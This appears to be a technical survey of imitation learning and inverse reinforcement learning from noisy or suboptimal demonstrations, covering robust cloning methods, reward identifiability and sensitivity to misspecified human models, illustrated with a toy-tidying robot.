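Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, describe imperfect data with a mixture model. A share $\alpha$ of the recorded pairs comes from an expert and the rest from someone worse:

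$$\rho'(s,a) = \alpha\,\rho_E(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\rho_N(s,a),$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_N$ are the occupancies of the expert and the non-expert, counted over pairs of state and action. A flexible clone of this data follows the expert in state $s$ with probability

$$c(s) = \frac{\alpha\,d_E(s)}{\alpha\,d_E(s) + (1-\alpha)\,d_N(s)},$$

which is the expert's share of all visits to that state.

Suppose the tidying robot's owner supplies 100 demonstrations instead of photographs, and ten of them end with the toys under the sofa. All 100 start in the same messy room, so the clone heads for the sofa from there one time in ten. Once it has pushed a few toys that way, it is in states that only the bad demonstrators visited, where $c(s)$ is zero and it copies their behavior completely. A thousand demonstrations in the same proportions would only make the clone reproduce this mixture more exactly.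 GAIL and other methods that match occupancies also reproduce the mixture.

The mixture model does not specify which component represents the expert, so an agent that separated the two groups perfectly would still have no basis for choosing which to copy. Every remedy therefore adds either a person's judgement of some of the data or an assumption about how the good data differ from the bad.

### Weighting demonstrations by quality

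If people have judged the demonstrations, the agent can count the better ones more. Let $c(s,a)$ be the probability that a recorded pair came from the expert, which equals $\alpha\rho_E(s,a)/\rho'(s,a)$. Weighting each pair's loss $L$ by $c/\alpha$ recovers the average loss on expert data alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho'}\left[\frac{c(s,a)}{\alpha}\,L(s,a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[L(s,a)\big].$$

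The correction is only as accurate as the scores. If an unsure judge gives the ten sofa demonstrations a score of 0.5 and the other 90 a score of 1, the sofa demonstrations' share of the total weight falls from 10% to about 5%, not to zero.

Tangkaratt and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Wu and colleagues that uses such scores differently. It mixes the agent's behaviour, $\rho_\pi$, with bad behaviour, $\rho_N$, and trains the agent so that the mixture $\alpha\rho_\pi + (1-\alpha)\rho_N$ matches the demonstrations. The added behaviour accounts for the bad part of the data, so the agent only has to match the expert part. The method requires $\alpha$ and a description of the bad behaviour, which Wu's group estimated from demonstrations with confidence scores.

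A small set of trusted demonstrations can replace the scores. Discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC) trains a classifier to distinguish the trusted set from the rest, then uses the classifier's output to weight the cloning loss.

Other methods take the weights from the policy itself and need no quality labels. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes one by Sasaki and Yamashina that weights each pair by the probability the previous version of the policy gave to the recorded action. With log loss $\ell$, this weight is $e^{-\ell}$, the same as in the optimistic version of distributionally robust optimisation. In a state where 90% of demonstrators take one action and 10% take another, a plain clone gives the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. One round of reweighting changes these to 0.988 and 0.012, and a second changes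 them to 0.999 and 0.001.

The process converges on the most common action, which can be wrong even when most demonstrators are right. If 30% of demonstrators correctly go to the low shelf, 30% correctly go to the high shelf and 40% wrongly go to the sofa, the robot ends up at the sofa. Liu and colleagues add that a bad example with a large weight in one round is weighted even more heavily in the next, while a correct example that the policy predicts poorly loses weight.

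### Two classifiers and a symmetric loss

Tangkaratt and colleagues' method, RIL-Co, needs no quality labels. It is motivated by a flaw in GAIL that appears only once the agent is doing well. Suppose 60% of the demonstration data is good and the agent behaves like the expert 80% of the time. Expert behaviour is then more common in the agent's data than in the demonstrations, so GAIL's classifier, which supplies the reward, learns to penalise it. Progress therefore stalls when the agent behaves like the expert about 60% of the time.

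RIL-Co adds bad demonstrations to the classifier's negative examples. A share $\lambda$ of the negatives is non-expert behaviour, and the rest is the agent's own. Tangkaratt and colleagues assume that the agent's behaviour is itself a blend, with a share $\kappa$ like the expert's and the rest like the bad demonstrators'. They also use a symmetric loss, for which $L_1 + L_0$ is constant. The classifier's average loss is then

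$$R = \big(\alpha - \kappa(1-\lambda)\big)\,R_{\text{clean}} + \text{const},$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is its loss at telling true expert behaviour from true non-expert behaviour. The factor in brackets is the expert share among the positives minus the expert share among the negatives, and it plays the same part as $J$ did for random label errors. While it is positive, the best classifier for the contaminated data is also the best one for clean data.

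Since $\kappa$ is at most 1, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps the factor positive whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.5. A larger $\lambda$ would allow worse data; with $\lambda = 0.8$, the inequality holds for any $\alpha$ above 0.2. But the bad demonstrations are unlabelled, so the method has to estimate which they are, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on those estimates.

Two classifiers make these guesses. Each trains on its own half of the demonstrations, picks out the pairs in that half that look least like expert behaviour, and passes them to the other as negatives. Neither trains on its own guesses, because doing so could make it more and more confident in a mistake.

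The tests used four simulated walking and running robots. The noisiest data combined 10,000 expert pairs with 7,500 pairs from five weaker policies, so 43% were bad. RIL-Co did best at the three higher noise levels. At the lowest, it did about as well as GAIL, and with clean demonstrations GAIL tended to do better. Replacing the symmetric loss or using a single classifier made the results worse.

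The assumption about $\kappa$ is strong because an agent can fail in ways that no demonstrator did. Results can depend heavily on such assumptions. For example, VILD, a competing method, assumes that bad demonstrations are expert actions plus Gaussian noise. It matched RIL-Co when the errors had that form, but did poorly when only a tenth of the data came from weaker policies.

### The median of many blocks

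Liu and colleagues allow an adversary to replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the recorded pairs with arbitrary data. Plain cloning is vulnerable to this because it minimises an average, which a single extreme value can shift by any amount. They replace the average with a *median of means*.

Median of means shuffles the demonstrations, splits them into blocks, and takes the median of the blocks' average losses. If ten of 100 demonstrations are bad and there are 21 blocks of four or five, at least 11 blocks are clean, meaning they contain no bad demonstrations, even if each bad one lands in a different block. Because the clean blocks are a majority, the median always lies between two of their averages or equals one, however extreme the other averages are. If each good demonstration has a loss of 1 and each bad one a loss of 50, the ordinary average is 5.9 and the median of means is 1. With 20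 blocks, the bad demonstrations could affect half of them, and this guarantee would no longer hold.

More blocks leave a larger clean majority, but each average covers fewer demonstrations and varies more. Liu and colleagues' theorem requires blocks of at most $1/(3\varepsilon)$ items, which here means at least 30 blocks, two thirds of them clean. The items in the theorem are state-action pairs, not whole demonstrations, so if a tenth of the pairs are corrupted, a block can hold only three pairs, however long the recordings are.

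To train a policy this way, they compare it with a rival policy $\pi'$:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\pi'}\ \operatorname{median}_j\big(\ell_j(\pi) - \ell_j(\pi')\big),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the average log loss in block $j$. A policy does well if no rival has a much lower loss on the median block. At each step, the algorithm reshuffles the data, finds the block with the median difference, and improves both policies on that block.

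The theorem bounds how far the learned policy is from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Corruption adds only a term of order $\varepsilon$ to the bound, but more data does not shrink that term. The bound on lost reward is much weaker because it multiplies the square root of the policy error by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.1, this bound is about thirty times the largest total reward an agent could earn, ignoring constants.

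The method did far better in practice than this bound suggests. Liu and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots with 60,000 recorded pairs, replacing up to 20% of the actions with random or extreme ones. With this corrupted data, median-of-means cloning performed nearly as well as ordinary cloning did with clean data, although it took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train. Ordinary cloning did much worse with the corrupted data, and adding more corrupted data did not help.

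Those corrupted actions were scattered at random, so they did not reinforce one another the way the actions of ten people who all push toys under the sofa would. Every demonstration begins in the messy room, where the other 90 people outnumber these ten. But only the ten show what to do once the toys are halfway under the sofa, so the robot is safe only if it never reaches that point.

### When no policy fits the demonstrations

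The theorem also assumes that one of the candidate policies is exactly the expert's. Under the same assumption, plain cloning has a stronger guarantee than researchers long believed. The older analysis counted wrong actions and concluded that the reward a clone loses can grow with the square of the task's length, because its errors compound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with log loss can avoid this quadratic growth.

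The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising the log loss selects the policy that best explains whole attempts. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the result in squared Hellinger distance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

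$$H^2\big(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}\big) \leq \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $P_\pi$ is the distribution of whole attempts under policy $\pi$, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.034. If an attempt earns between 0 and 1 in total, the clone earns at most about 0.18 less than the demonstrator.

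But $\pi^*$ is the policy that produced the demonstrations, good or bad. If the data come from a mixture of good and bad policies, and some candidate policy can reproduce that mixture, the theorem guarantees that cloning will converge to it.

Often no candidate can. Mixing demonstrators may be enough to cause this. If one person always works quickly and another always slowly, a policy without memory can only switch between the two speeds from step to step, which neither person did. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore asked how much worse the learned policy is than the best candidate:

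$$H^2\big(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}\big) \leq C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} H^2\big(P_\pi, P_{\pi^*}\big) + \text{(an error that shrinks with more data)}.$$

For log-loss cloning, $C$ grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$. It also grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio of the demonstrator's probability for an action to a candidate's. If that ratio is unbounded, so is $C$. If a candidate matches the demonstrator almost perfectly but gives zero probability to an action that appears once, in a single odd demonstration, its log loss is infinite, and cloning selects a candidate that is mediocre everywhere instead.

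The *rho-estimator*, a method from statistics, puts a limit on what any one demonstration can contribute. It also compares each policy with rivals. For a demonstration that is $x$ times as probable under the policy as under the rival, it charges

$$\frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1}$$

instead of $-\log x$. A demonstration that is a hundred times less probable under the policy costs 0.82, compared with 4.6 under log loss, and an impossible one costs 1 instead of infinity. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that $C$ is then a constant, whatever the length of the task.

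The rho-estimator helps with bad demonstrations when the candidate policies include the expert's but none that reproduces the mixture of good and bad demonstrations. If a tenth of the demonstrations are bad, the expert's policy is within a squared Hellinger distance of about 0.10 of the data, and the rho-estimator finds a policy within a constant multiple of that distance.

The rho-estimator is hard to compute because it has to multiply probabilities over whole attempts and search over pairs of policies. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that for any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, $C$ grows at least in proportion to $T$ in the worst case, although the best candidate's misfit is tiny in their example. They also showed that for a simple family of sequence models, no algorithm with a practical running time can keep $C$ constant or nearly so, assuming that learning parity with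 noise is as hard as cryptographers believe. Learning parity with noise is itself a problem of learning from wrong labels, in which the learner has to find a hidden rule when some of the answers are randomly flipped.

When each step has only two possible actions, an algorithm can reduce $C$ to about $T/K$ by treating $K$ steps as one block, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$.

### An expert who slips at every step

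In the mixture model, some demonstrations are entirely good. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies an expert who, at each step, takes the right action with probability $1-\eta$ and a random one otherwise. The goal is to match what the expert would do without the random actions.

Recordings of an expert who sometimes slips are a very poor source for learning how a flawless expert would act. If each step independently has a chance $\eta$ of a slip, an attempt of $T$ steps contains no slips with probability $(1-\eta)^T$. With a slip rate of 5%, about one attempt in 170 has no slips over 100 steps, and about one in 28,500 over 200 steps. A slip can lead to states that a flawless expert would never reach, so the recordings may contain almost nothing about the later part of a flawless attempt. Sriraman and colleagues proved that in the worst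 case the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with $T$, even if the learner knows the slip rate and the distribution of wrong actions.

Learning is much easier if the learner can question the expert during training. The learner chooses its own actions and asks what the expert would do in each state it reaches. The expert's answers still contain mistakes, but these no longer change which state comes next. The number of rounds needed then grows only as a power of $T$.

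If the expert always intends the same action in a given state, the learner can identify it as the most common action without knowing the slip rate $\eta$, provided the slips are spread over many wrong actions. Suppose no wrong action accounts for more than a share $\rho$ of the slips. The intended action then has a probability of at least $1-\eta$ and each wrong action at most $\eta\rho$, so the intended action is the most common as long as $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$. With $\rho = 0.001$, this holds even at a slip rate of 90%. If demonstrators all make the same mistake ($\rho = 1$), it holds only when the slip rate is below 50%.

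Language-model developers use a version of this called *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores each word of it. Sriraman and colleagues changed this so that the student always wrote its most probable next word during training. They first tested the change on finding the remainder when the sum of 31 numbers is divided by 7, using a teacher that made errors on 20% of words and wrote nonsense after its first error. Their version learned to answer perfectly, while cloning and standard distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions. They then tested school mathematics problems, making the teacher's word choice so random that its accuracy fell from 60% to zero. One of their two variants still taught the student to solve some problems, while every other method stayed at zero.

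### Systems that use some extra information

Three systems from 2026 learn from data of mixed quality by collecting information that RIL-Co and median-of-means cloning don't use. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) record who made each demonstration. If 90% of one person's actions are good and only 10% of another's, a good action is nine times as likely to have come from the first person. A classifier that learns to guess the demonstrator therefore also learns to separate good actions from bad. Their method, LEOS-IL, alternates between rating the people and rating the actions. It could still rate good actions as bad and bad ones as good, so an expert checks five actions to prevent this. Checking only one worked about as well.

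They tested it on simulated robots using six demonstrators. The table shows the average reward for two of the robots. The last column shows GAIL trained on only the good data, which a real user could not pick out.

| Robot | Good data | Cloning | GAIL | RIL-Co | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50% | 1,342 | 1,387 | 102 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Ant | 10% | 1,473 | 1,440 | 2 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
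| HalfCheetah | 50% | 2,318 | 3,036 | 1,632 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 3,754 | 3,163 | 964 | 7,335 | 9,194 |

RIL-Co's collapse fits its theory, which requires more than half of the data to be good. But the comparison favours LEOS-IL in two ways. Pan and colleagues set one of LEOS-IL's parameters to the true share of good data. They also built every demonstrator from the same good policy and the same bad one, as the method assumes, whereas real people make different mistakes from one another.

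*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires more input from the designer. It starts with a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality. Hand-written rules then describe each action in words, covering how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how to correct the movement. A language model learns to produce these descriptions, and the policy learns to choose actions whose descriptions match those of the expert's actions.

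When a robot arm had to push two blocks to their targets, the method succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with 34.4% for cloning on the expert data. When the arm had to put a lid on a box, the rates were 80.4% and 54.8%. The wording of the descriptions contributed little to the gain on the lid task, since plain categories with the same content reached 82.0%. Their accuracy mattered more, and success fell to 55.6% with randomly shuffled descriptions and to 55.2% with descriptions written by a general-purpose model, o4-mini. When only a third of the supposed expert data for the lid task was genuine, the method still succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% for cloning.

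A deployed robot also produces data of mixed quality. Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation*, start with a policy cloned from 200 human demonstrations per task and let it run. The only new supervision is a pass or fail for each attempt. A second network learns from these outcomes to estimate the value of short sequences of actions. The method marks the top 40% of the robot's sequences as good and the bottom 40% as bad, and leaves the rest unmarked. The policy then trains on all of them with the mark as an extra input, so it can learn from failures without imitating them. To act, the robot sets the mark to "good", generates several sequences and carries out the one with the highest estimated value.

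Ren and colleagues report that the method consistently improved the original policy, in simulation and on real robots, and outperformed strong imitation and offline reinforcement learning methods. But it relies on correct outcome labels. If the owner marked rooms with toys under the sofa as successes, the estimated value of every sequence leading to such rooms would rise, and the robot would learn to produce those sequences when asked for good ones.

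## Inferring a reward from imperfect demonstrators

Behaviour cloning copies what demonstrators did, including their mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what they wanted, so that an agent can pursue a goal its demonstrators often missed. This requires an assumption about how people turn preferences into actions, called a *behavioural model*. Someone who pushes toys under the sofa may want them there, or may want them on a shelf and be in a hurry. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner cannot recover both the reward and the behavioural model from a single set of behaviour, even if it favours the simplest combination of the two (recounted in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*).

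The approach can work on a very large scale with an assumed model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward with 360 million parameters that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with a correct model of the person's behaviour and observations of them in every state, the learner cannot fully determine the reward. With success examples, the ambiguity came from not knowing how often the user visited each state. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

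The simplest change multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Another moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If a thrown toy lands in the chest half the time, paying 2 for a hit and 0 for a miss is equivalent to paying 1 for every throw. The remaining change, *potential shaping*, moves reward between earlier and later steps. To the reward for each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, it adds

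$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Suppose the tidying robot can carry a toy straight to the shelf or put it in a basket first. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a designer could add 99 to the reward for putting the toy in the basket and subtract 100 from the reward for taking it out. The later loss counts for $0.99 \times 100 = 99$ at the time of the first step, so the changes cancel and the robot has no reason to act differently.

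### Slips and biases

The most common way to allow for mistakes is the *Boltzmann model*, which describes people as noisily rational. A person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ is now a rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they choose the best action more and more reliably.

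Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that an optimal decision-maker would normally choose one action in each state, so economists attribute the apparent randomness to factors that the decision-maker sees and the observer does not. The formula does not distinguish mistakes from choices made for good reasons that nobody recorded.

In a choice between two actions, the model turns choice frequencies directly into a difference in value. If someone chooses the first action with probability $p$, the difference is

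$$Q^*_1 - Q^*_2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the tidying robot's owner wants toys on the low shelf but accidentally pushes them under the sofa in 10% of demonstrations. The learner infers that the shelf's reward is higher by $\ln 9/\beta$, or about $2.2/\beta$. A robot that maximises this reward will use the shelf every time, whereas one trained to imitate the owner would copy the slips. A wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm here because it only rescales the difference.

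Now suppose a habit leads the owner to push toys under the sofa 60% of the time. The inferred difference becomes $\ln(0.4/0.6)/\beta$, or about $-0.4/\beta$, so the robot always pushes toys under the sofa. More demonstrations would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong preference.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, given unlimited data, the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies if, in every state, the person takes every action with positive probability and takes the best action more often than any other.

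This guarantee covers only the top choice. Suppose the owner uses the low shelf 70% of the time, the sofa 20% and the high shelf 10%. The learner correctly ranks the low shelf first but wrongly ranks the sofa above the high shelf. If the robot later works in a room without a low shelf, it will hide the toys under the sofa. To recover the whole ranking of policies, the learner must be right about everything except $\beta$. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal demonstrators has no guarantee under any mismatch, even for the best policy.

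### Aiming to beat the demonstrator

One way to avoid depending on how people make mistakes is to treat the unknown reward as an adversary's choice. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire proposed this in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). They describe behaviour by features, such as how much of the time the floor is clear and how much of the time a child can reach the toys. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights $w_i$ that are not negative and add up to one. The agent solves

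$$\max_\pi\ \min_w\ \sum_i w_i\,\big(\mu_i(\pi) - \mu_i(E)\big),$$

where $\mu_i(\pi)$ is the agent's average for feature $i$ and $\mu_i(E)$ is the demonstrator's. Matching the demonstrator gives a value of zero, so the best policy is at least as good under every possible weighting. If the demonstrator keeps the floor clear 70% of the time and the toys within reach 60% of the time, a policy that achieves 80% and 75% is better by at least 0.10 whatever the owner values.

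A demonstration that is poor on every feature only lowers the standard the agent must beat. But demonstrations of hiding toys under the sofa raise the standard for a clear floor and lower it for reachable toys, which shifts the agent's effort towards clearing the floor. The designer must also know which features are good. If the only feature is a clear floor, hiding toys under the sofa scores highest under every weighting the adversary can choose.

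Ranked demonstrations provide information about the direction of improvement. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues published in 2019, learns a reward $r(\tau)$ for whole recordings from judgements about which of two recordings is better. It models these judgements with

$$\Pr(\tau_j \text{ is better than } \tau_i) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_j)}}{e^{r(\tau_i)} + e^{r(\tau_j)}}.$$

If the better recordings consistently leave fewer toys on the floor, the learned reward can keep rising for rooms tidier than any in the recordings, and the agent can surpass every demonstrator. But a judge who sees only a clear floor will also rank recordings highly when the toys are hidden under the sofa, and the agent will learn to hide even more of them there.

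D-REX, from 2020, ranks attempts without a judge by assuming that noisier attempts are worse. It trains a clone to imitate the demonstrators, adds increasing amounts of random action to the clone, and ranks the noisier attempts lower. This suits demonstrators who are better than chance. But if the clone always heads for the sofa, random actions will sometimes leave a toy on the shelf, and D-REX will rank those better attempts below the ones that hide every toy.

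### Feasible reward sets

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires a declared bound on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward compatible with all the bounds. Earlier work by Poiani and colleagues showed that weaker demonstrators help narrow the possible rewards, but it also required one optimal demonstrator.

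Let $d_k$ be demonstrator $k$'s occupancy, counted over pairs of state and action. Under a reward $r$, the demonstrator's *suboptimality* is

$$\operatorname{SubOpt}(r,d_k) = \max_{d}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a),$$

where the maximum covers every achievable occupancy. If the declared bound is $\epsilon_k$, the *feasible reward set* contains the rewards with $\operatorname{SubOpt}(r,d_k) \leq \epsilon_k$ for every demonstrator. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to one over all state-action pairs, since otherwise anyone could meet a bound by shrinking the reward.

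Each bound means that no policy beats the demonstrator by more than $\epsilon_k$. For any one rival policy this is a linear inequality in $r$, but there are far too many rivals to list. Kim and colleagues therefore add an unknown $v(s)$ for each state, an upper limit on the discounted reward obtainable from there. A reward is feasible if some $v$ satisfies

$$v(s) \geq r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad \text{for every } s, a,$$

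$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a) \leq \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $P$ gives the transition probabilities and $\mu_0$ the probabilities of the starting states. A standard linear-programming algorithm can search this set.

A simplified version of the tidying task shows how the constraints combine. It has only two actions, using the low shelf and using the sofa, with rewards that add up to one. Let $g$ be the shelf's reward minus the sofa's, which can lie between −1 and 1. The owner finds the sofa worthless, so the true $g$ is 1. Anna always uses the shelf and has a declared bound of 0, which requires $g \geq 0$. Ben always uses the sofa and has a declared bound of 1, which requires only $g \leq 1$. Every reward that satisfies both constraints ranks the shelf at least as high as the sofa. Adding a hundred more people like Ben, with the same honest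 bound, would not rule out any more rewards.

**The two recovery guarantees.** Both concern the largest suboptimality that the truly best policy, with occupancy $d^*$, has under any reward left in the set. Kim and colleagues call this the gap. The first guarantee is

$$\text{gap} \leq \min_{(d,\epsilon)}\big\{\|d-d^*\|_1 + \epsilon\big\},$$

where $(d,\epsilon)$ ranges over all weighted averages of the demonstrators and their bounds, and $\|d-d^*\|_1$ adds up the differences between the two occupancies. The gap is therefore small if some blend of demonstrators comes close to the best policy and has a small average bound.

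The second guarantee doesn't require anyone to be close to the best policy. Take any reward $\tilde r$ under which $d^*$ falls short by more than $\delta$. Some demonstrator has to expose it, by comparison with a reward $r'$ under which $d^*$ is optimal. Two conditions are needed. Under $r'$, the demonstrator's suboptimality must be at most the declared bound and no more than $\delta$ below it. Moving from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ must also increase the lead of $d^*$ over the demonstrator. The demonstrator's suboptimality under $\tilde r$ is then

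$$\operatorname{SubOpt}(\tilde r,d^*) + \sum_{s,a}(\tilde r-r')(d^*-d_k) + \operatorname{SubOpt}(r',d_k) > \delta + 0 + (\epsilon_k-\delta) = \epsilon_k,$$

so the bound rules $\tilde r$ out. If this works for every such reward, the gap is at most $\delta$. People who each know a different part of a task can therefore reveal the whole reward together, provided their bounds are almost exact.

Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which the first guarantee becomes arbitrarily strong while likelihood and ranking methods stay wrong by a constant amount. In the case for likelihood methods, one demonstrator almost always takes the right action, and many others always take the wrong one and have an honest bound of 1. The feasible-set method gets no information from these others. A likelihood method that assigns a fixed rationality parameter $\beta$ to each bound is influenced by every one of them,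 and with $\beta = 1$ for everybody, two are enough to reverse the preference. With a smaller $\beta$ for poor demonstrators, it takes more of them to reverse the preference, but only $\beta = 0$ prevents the reversal however many there are.

The argument against ranking methods uses an example in which every ranking is correct. Two mediocre demonstrators, who mostly take the second-best action, and one perfect demonstrator each rank above a bad one. Most of these comparisons favour the second-best action. Because the rewards must add up to one, T-REX's formula gives that action all the reward. The example doesn't compare the perfect demonstrator with the mediocre ones, and adding both comparisons would move the reward to the best action.

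Kim and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, some of them useful shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. They compared their method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of the Boltzmann model in which people balance reward against keeping their actions varied. The table shows how suboptimal the truly best policy is under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

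| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Each knows more than the last | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Each knows one portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to judge answers to arithmetic tasks that required calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The feasible-set method scored a perfect answer above one with at most one mistake 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would achieve, because most of its training data was wrong.

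### When a declared bound is too tight

In this method, a bound smaller than the demonstrator's true suboptimality is the equivalent of a false positive. The recovery theorems assume that this never happens. In the example, suppose someone assumes Ben is nearly perfect and sets his bound to 0.1. His constraint becomes $g \leq 0.1$, which excludes the true reward. The shelf still ranks at least as high as the sofa, but only because Anna's bound is exact. If Anna's bound were a cautious 0.2 and Ben's were 0, the remaining values of $g$ would run from −0.2 to 0, and every reward in the set would rank the sofa at least as high as the shelf.

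Adding 98 more people like Anna, each with a bound of 0.2, would not help, because an intersection ignores how many demonstrators agree. A likelihood method would infer the correct preference from 99 people using the shelf and one using the sofa. Ignoring the count protects the intersection from many bad demonstrators whose bounds are correct, but it also lets one demonstrator with a false bound permanently remove the true reward.

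The contradiction also doesn't leave the set of feasible rewards empty, because a constant reward makes every policy equally good and so satisfies any collection of bounds. Kim and colleagues avoid such uninformative rewards by choosing the feasible reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a poor baseline policy, but this choice cannot recover a reward that the bounds exclude. One of their optional constraints could expose the error. If someone also stated that Anna outperforms Ben by at least 0.5, no reward could satisfy both this constraint and Ben's false bound of 0.1, and the algorithm would report that no solution exists.

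The first guarantee still holds despite the false bound, but it offers little protection. With Anna's bound at 0.2 and Ben's at 0, the shelf policy falls short by at most 0.2 under any remaining reward. But a robot that maximises the reward with $g = -0.2$ uses the sofa every time and loses the full 1.0 under the true reward. The gap measures how well the right policy does under the learned reward, while the owner cares about how well the learned policy does under the true reward.

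A loose bound is safer, since it only fails to exclude wrong rewards. But tight bounds are tempting because they exclude more rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to narrow the set of possible rewards if the bound is below the share of time spent in new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. If 100 pairs have been seen and the demonstrator spends half their time outside them, the bound must be below 0.005 to meet this condition. When the true values are unknown, they suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. In the grid experiments, they declared a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, whether the demonstrator knew one portal or all 20.

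### Small mismatches and large reward errors

A declared bound replaces assumptions about how people err, but the method still needs the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that small errors in either can prevent the standard behavioural models from recovering exactly the right optimal policies. In 2024 they proved that the result may not even be similar to the truth when the error is small, contrary to what they had expected.

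They measured the distance between two rewards by removing the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies, scaling both to the same size and comparing what is left. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. For the Boltzmann, maximum-entropy and optimality models, any error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, except in environments where actions have no effect.

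The basket example shows why, since the added rewards of 99 and −100 cancel only if $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the true discount factor is 0.98, the later loss counts for 98, and using the basket gains 1 overall. Multiplying both added rewards by 1,000 raises that gain to 1,000, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function. A learner that assumes 0.99 cannot rule out such a reward function, because under its assumption the added rewards don't affect behaviour.

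Errors about the environment have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid in which a step to the right goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these movements, and another −1 for going straight and 2 for either diagonal, so a step to the right averages 1 under both. On a grid that isn't slippery, the same step gets 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on misjudging which options a person had, which can be catastrophic. For example, if an owner never uses a high shelf because they can't reach it, a learner that doesn't account for their reach may infer that they dislike the shelf.

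A small error in the observed choices can reverse the inferred reward when someone is nearly indifferent. If the owner uses the low shelf 51% of the time and the learner estimates 49%, the inferred preference has the opposite sign, and the distance between the two rewards is 1. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not prevent this, because adding a constant makes a reward larger without making any preference stronger.

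### When better models of people do help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. However, they also showed that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but leads to a very wrong inferred reward. The construction makes the person deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

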